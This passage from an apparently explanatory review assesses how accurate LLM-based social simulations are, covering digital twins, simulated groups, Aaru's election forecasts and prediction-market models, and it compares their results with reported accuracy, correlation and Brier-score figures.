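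Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and asked the twins the same questions. The studies had 164 outcomes, and many used unpublished material, so the language model was unlikely to have seen the answers.

The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers.

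| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Giving digital twins hundreds of a person's answers about their character, abilities and preferences barely improved accuracy. It raised the correlation, but only to a low 0.20. The twins also varied less than the people, relied on stereotypes and behaved too rationally.

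The digital twins' average answer to a question differed from the real average by about 0.35 standard deviations. A survey of eight to ten randomly chosen people would be about as accurate. This error comes mostly from bias, so adding more twins would not remove it.

The result is strong evidence against using these twins to predict individuals in new situations. It is weaker evidence against twins built from interviews, which may record more useful facts than questionnaires do, and against twins built with newer models.

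### The defenders' reply

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept most of these faults but consider them fixable. They name five problems: answers that are too uniform, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, excessive agreeableness, human-like results from mechanisms unlike a person's, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. In one game they describe, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Language models nearly always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely, with a median of 17.

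They recommend giving the model much more data about each person, citing Twin-2K-500 as an example. Five months later, Peng and colleagues published a test of digital twins built from that dataset, and the extra data barely helped. It is still unclear whether other proposed remedies would work. Researchers could train models on social science data, or ask a model to predict as an expert instead of playing a person, which might reduce sycophancy.

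The best evidence Anthis and colleagues cite is a study of 70 survey experiments by Hewitt and colleagues. After adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the real effects, compared with 0.84 for ordinary people's predictions and 0.82 for GPT-3.5's. The correlations for two versions of GPT-3 were only −0.09 and 0.25. These figures are correlations, although Anthis and colleagues describe them as shares of the variation predicted. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83 percent of the variation.

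The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 supports their optimism. The ordinary people's score is a reason for some caution, because it means most of these effects were fairly easy to guess. As Anthis and colleagues point out, nobody reported how well GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, which would be the most useful to know in advance.

For now, they recommend simulations only for pilot studies and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. They also call for tests on events after the training cutoff and for public, preregistered predictions, and they had seen no examples of the latter. Vivalt (2026) has since run the first kind of test on newly published economics studies, but the language models forecast the effects directly, without simulating a society.

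### Groups that behave like human groups

There is some evidence that groups of language-model agents behave like groups of people. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, James He, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2024) examined whether 33,299 chatbots on a social network showed *homophily*, people's tendency to form communities with others like them. The chatbots formed communities around shared languages, and the 17,746 that mainly used English formed communities around similar content.

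The result for language is unsurprising, because a chatbot that writes in Japanese will tend to answer posts in Japanese. The result for English is more interesting, because the researchers had not instructed a community to form around each topic. But the pattern was already known, and the test measured a tendency rather than a forecast. The lead author works for Artificial Societies, a company that sells such simulations.

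Simulated groups can reproduce a pattern but get its strength wrong. According to Larooij and Törnberg, agents in the OASIS simulator showed the "herd effect" found on Reddit, where early likes or dislikes influence later reactions, but the agents were influenced more than people are. A company using the simulation to predict how far a post will spread would therefore overestimate the effect of early likes.

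### Aaru's election forecasts

Elections provide a clearer test because they have a date and a public result. Aaru, an American company, creates simulated voters, gives each a selection of news to suit their demographic group, and asks how they will vote. Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) reports that Aaru predicted a win for Kamala Harris in the Electoral College. Donald Trump won. The day before the vote, Aaru had given Semafor these probabilities:

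| Race | Aaru's favourite | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Trump, 73.3% | Trump |
| North Carolina | Trump, 62.1% | Trump |
| Georgia | Trump, 61.8% | Trump |
| Michigan | Harris, 63.3% | Trump |
| Nevada | Harris, 53.4% | Trump |
| Pennsylvania | Harris, 52.4% | Trump |
| Wisconsin | Harris, 50.9% | Trump |
| Montana (Senate) | Sheehy, 92.5% | Sheehy |
| Nebraska (Senate) | Fischer, 93.6% | Fischer |
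| Ohio (Senate) | Brown, 54.2% | Moreno |

Counting wrong favourites is a little unfair to Aaru, because a probability of 50.9 percent is hardly a prediction. The Brier score is a better measure. It is the average of

(probability given to an outcome − 1 if it happened, or 0 if it didn't)²

and lower is better. Aaru scored 0.226 on the seven presidential states, where giving each candidate 50 percent would have scored 0.25. So its simulated voters did slightly better than a coin toss in the close states. Even this says little, because the seven states tend to move together and amount to not much more than one test.

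Aaru responded that AI was still better than traditional polling. To support that claim, Aaru would have to score both its forecasts and the polls on the same races and dates. A comparison with prediction markets would require the same.

Aaru's best-known successes look far more impressive. Yield PRO's *No people, no problem* reports that Aaru came within 371 votes of the result in a New York congressional primary in June 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that its simulation of New York's mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count. But Fortune puts turnout at nearly 2 million, which fits the November 2025 general election much better than the June primary, so it isn't clear which election Aaru simulated.

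Both reports appeared after the elections, and a company can choose which forecasts to publicise. If it makes 20 forecasts whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, there is about a 75 percent chance that at least one lands within a quarter of a point of the result. To judge Aaru's accuracy, we would need all of its forecasts, including the failures. AIM Research's *Are AI Bots the New Voters?* describes another failure. Aaru predicted that Nikki Haley would win the 2024 Republican primary in New Hampshire, which Trump won by 11 points. Its cofounder Cam Fink blamed the use of too much polling data, which is odd because polls had Trump well ahead.

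Fink also told Semafor in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election. Polls were still plentiful before the November 2026 midterms. Aaru doesn't seem to have published a forecast for those elections.

Other commercial evidence mostly concerns surveys. Huxiu reports that Aaru took one day to reproduce a complex survey by the consulting firm EY, with closely matching results. EY had already done the survey, so this tested reproduction, not forecasting. Simile has built 400,000 digital twins for the pharmacy company CVS to study how to get people to take their medicine, but the number of twins isn't evidence of their accuracy. Huxiu notes that the industry has no common standard for accuracy.

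### Direct forecasts and market prices

A language model can also forecast an election directly, without simulating any voters. Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, asked ten chatbots in October 2026 who would win each chamber of Congress. When they could read polls and betting markets, all ten predicted that the Democrats would win both. Without that information, six expected the Republicans to keep the Senate. This is one blogger's informal test, but it shows why comparing such forecasts with a market is difficult, because a chatbot that repeats the market's price will look as accurate as the market without adding anything.

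SWM-Bench, Yu and colleagues' set of prediction-market records, allows for this by comparing each method with the market's last price, which GPT-5.5 barely beat.

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested their model that reasons about groups of traders on the same records. Besides the direction of price moves, they measured how closely the predicted moves followed the real ones in both size and direction:

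| Method | Correlation with real moves, Polymarket | Correlation with real moves, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reasons about groups | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Yu and colleagues' social world model | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.5, given the same news | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DLinear, prices only | 0.35 | −0.04 |

On Polymarket, a simple method that uses no news or information about people did almost as well as the model that reasons about groups. On Kalshi, that model's predictions had almost no correlation with the real moves. These results don't show that reasoning about groups generally improves forecasts, though it may help on some markets.

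The same training also helped the model imitate individuals. Its score on a test of writing replies as a particular person would rose from 2.4 to 3.4 out of 100, a large relative gain, but nearly all of the replies' content still failed to match. The model also rated how well replies represented a person's views, and the correlation between its ratings and people's real ratings rose from 0.54 to 0.65. Ordinary training on prices, without the reasoning about groups, achieved almost the same results.

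Giving the original model examples of a person's past behaviour worked slightly better than the new training on both tests of conversational preferences. A record of what a particular person has done may be more useful for predicting that person than what a model learns from a market.

The strongest result came from using the trained model to generate training data. It generated questions and answered them as participants in Twin-2K-500, using their profiles and the overall distribution of answers. A separate copy of the original model learned from these answers and then predicted real answers from people it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 44.5 to 60.0 percent, compared with 46.8 percent when the original model generated the data in the same way. Training on prices therefore seems to have improved the generated data, although the test involved predicting survey answers rather than events.

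### No direct comparison of the two designs

No published study appears to have compared a simulated society of interacting agents with a separately trained world model on the same real forecasting task. Zhao and colleagues come closest. They scored three methods on the same market prices: a trained social world model, a direct language-model forecaster, and a single model that describes groups of people in a few paragraphs of its reasoning. They chose not to run a full simulation with many agents because it would be costly and make it hard to tell which agents had improved or harmed the forecast.

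Özkan compared 40 simulated voters with a direct prediction of a past election, and neither method included a separately trained world model. Aaru forecast real elections in advance, but without a trained world model for comparison. The scores in these studies can't be combined into a ranking, because an error in a party's vote share, a wrong favourite in Michigan and a missed price move on Kalshi are different kinds of error.
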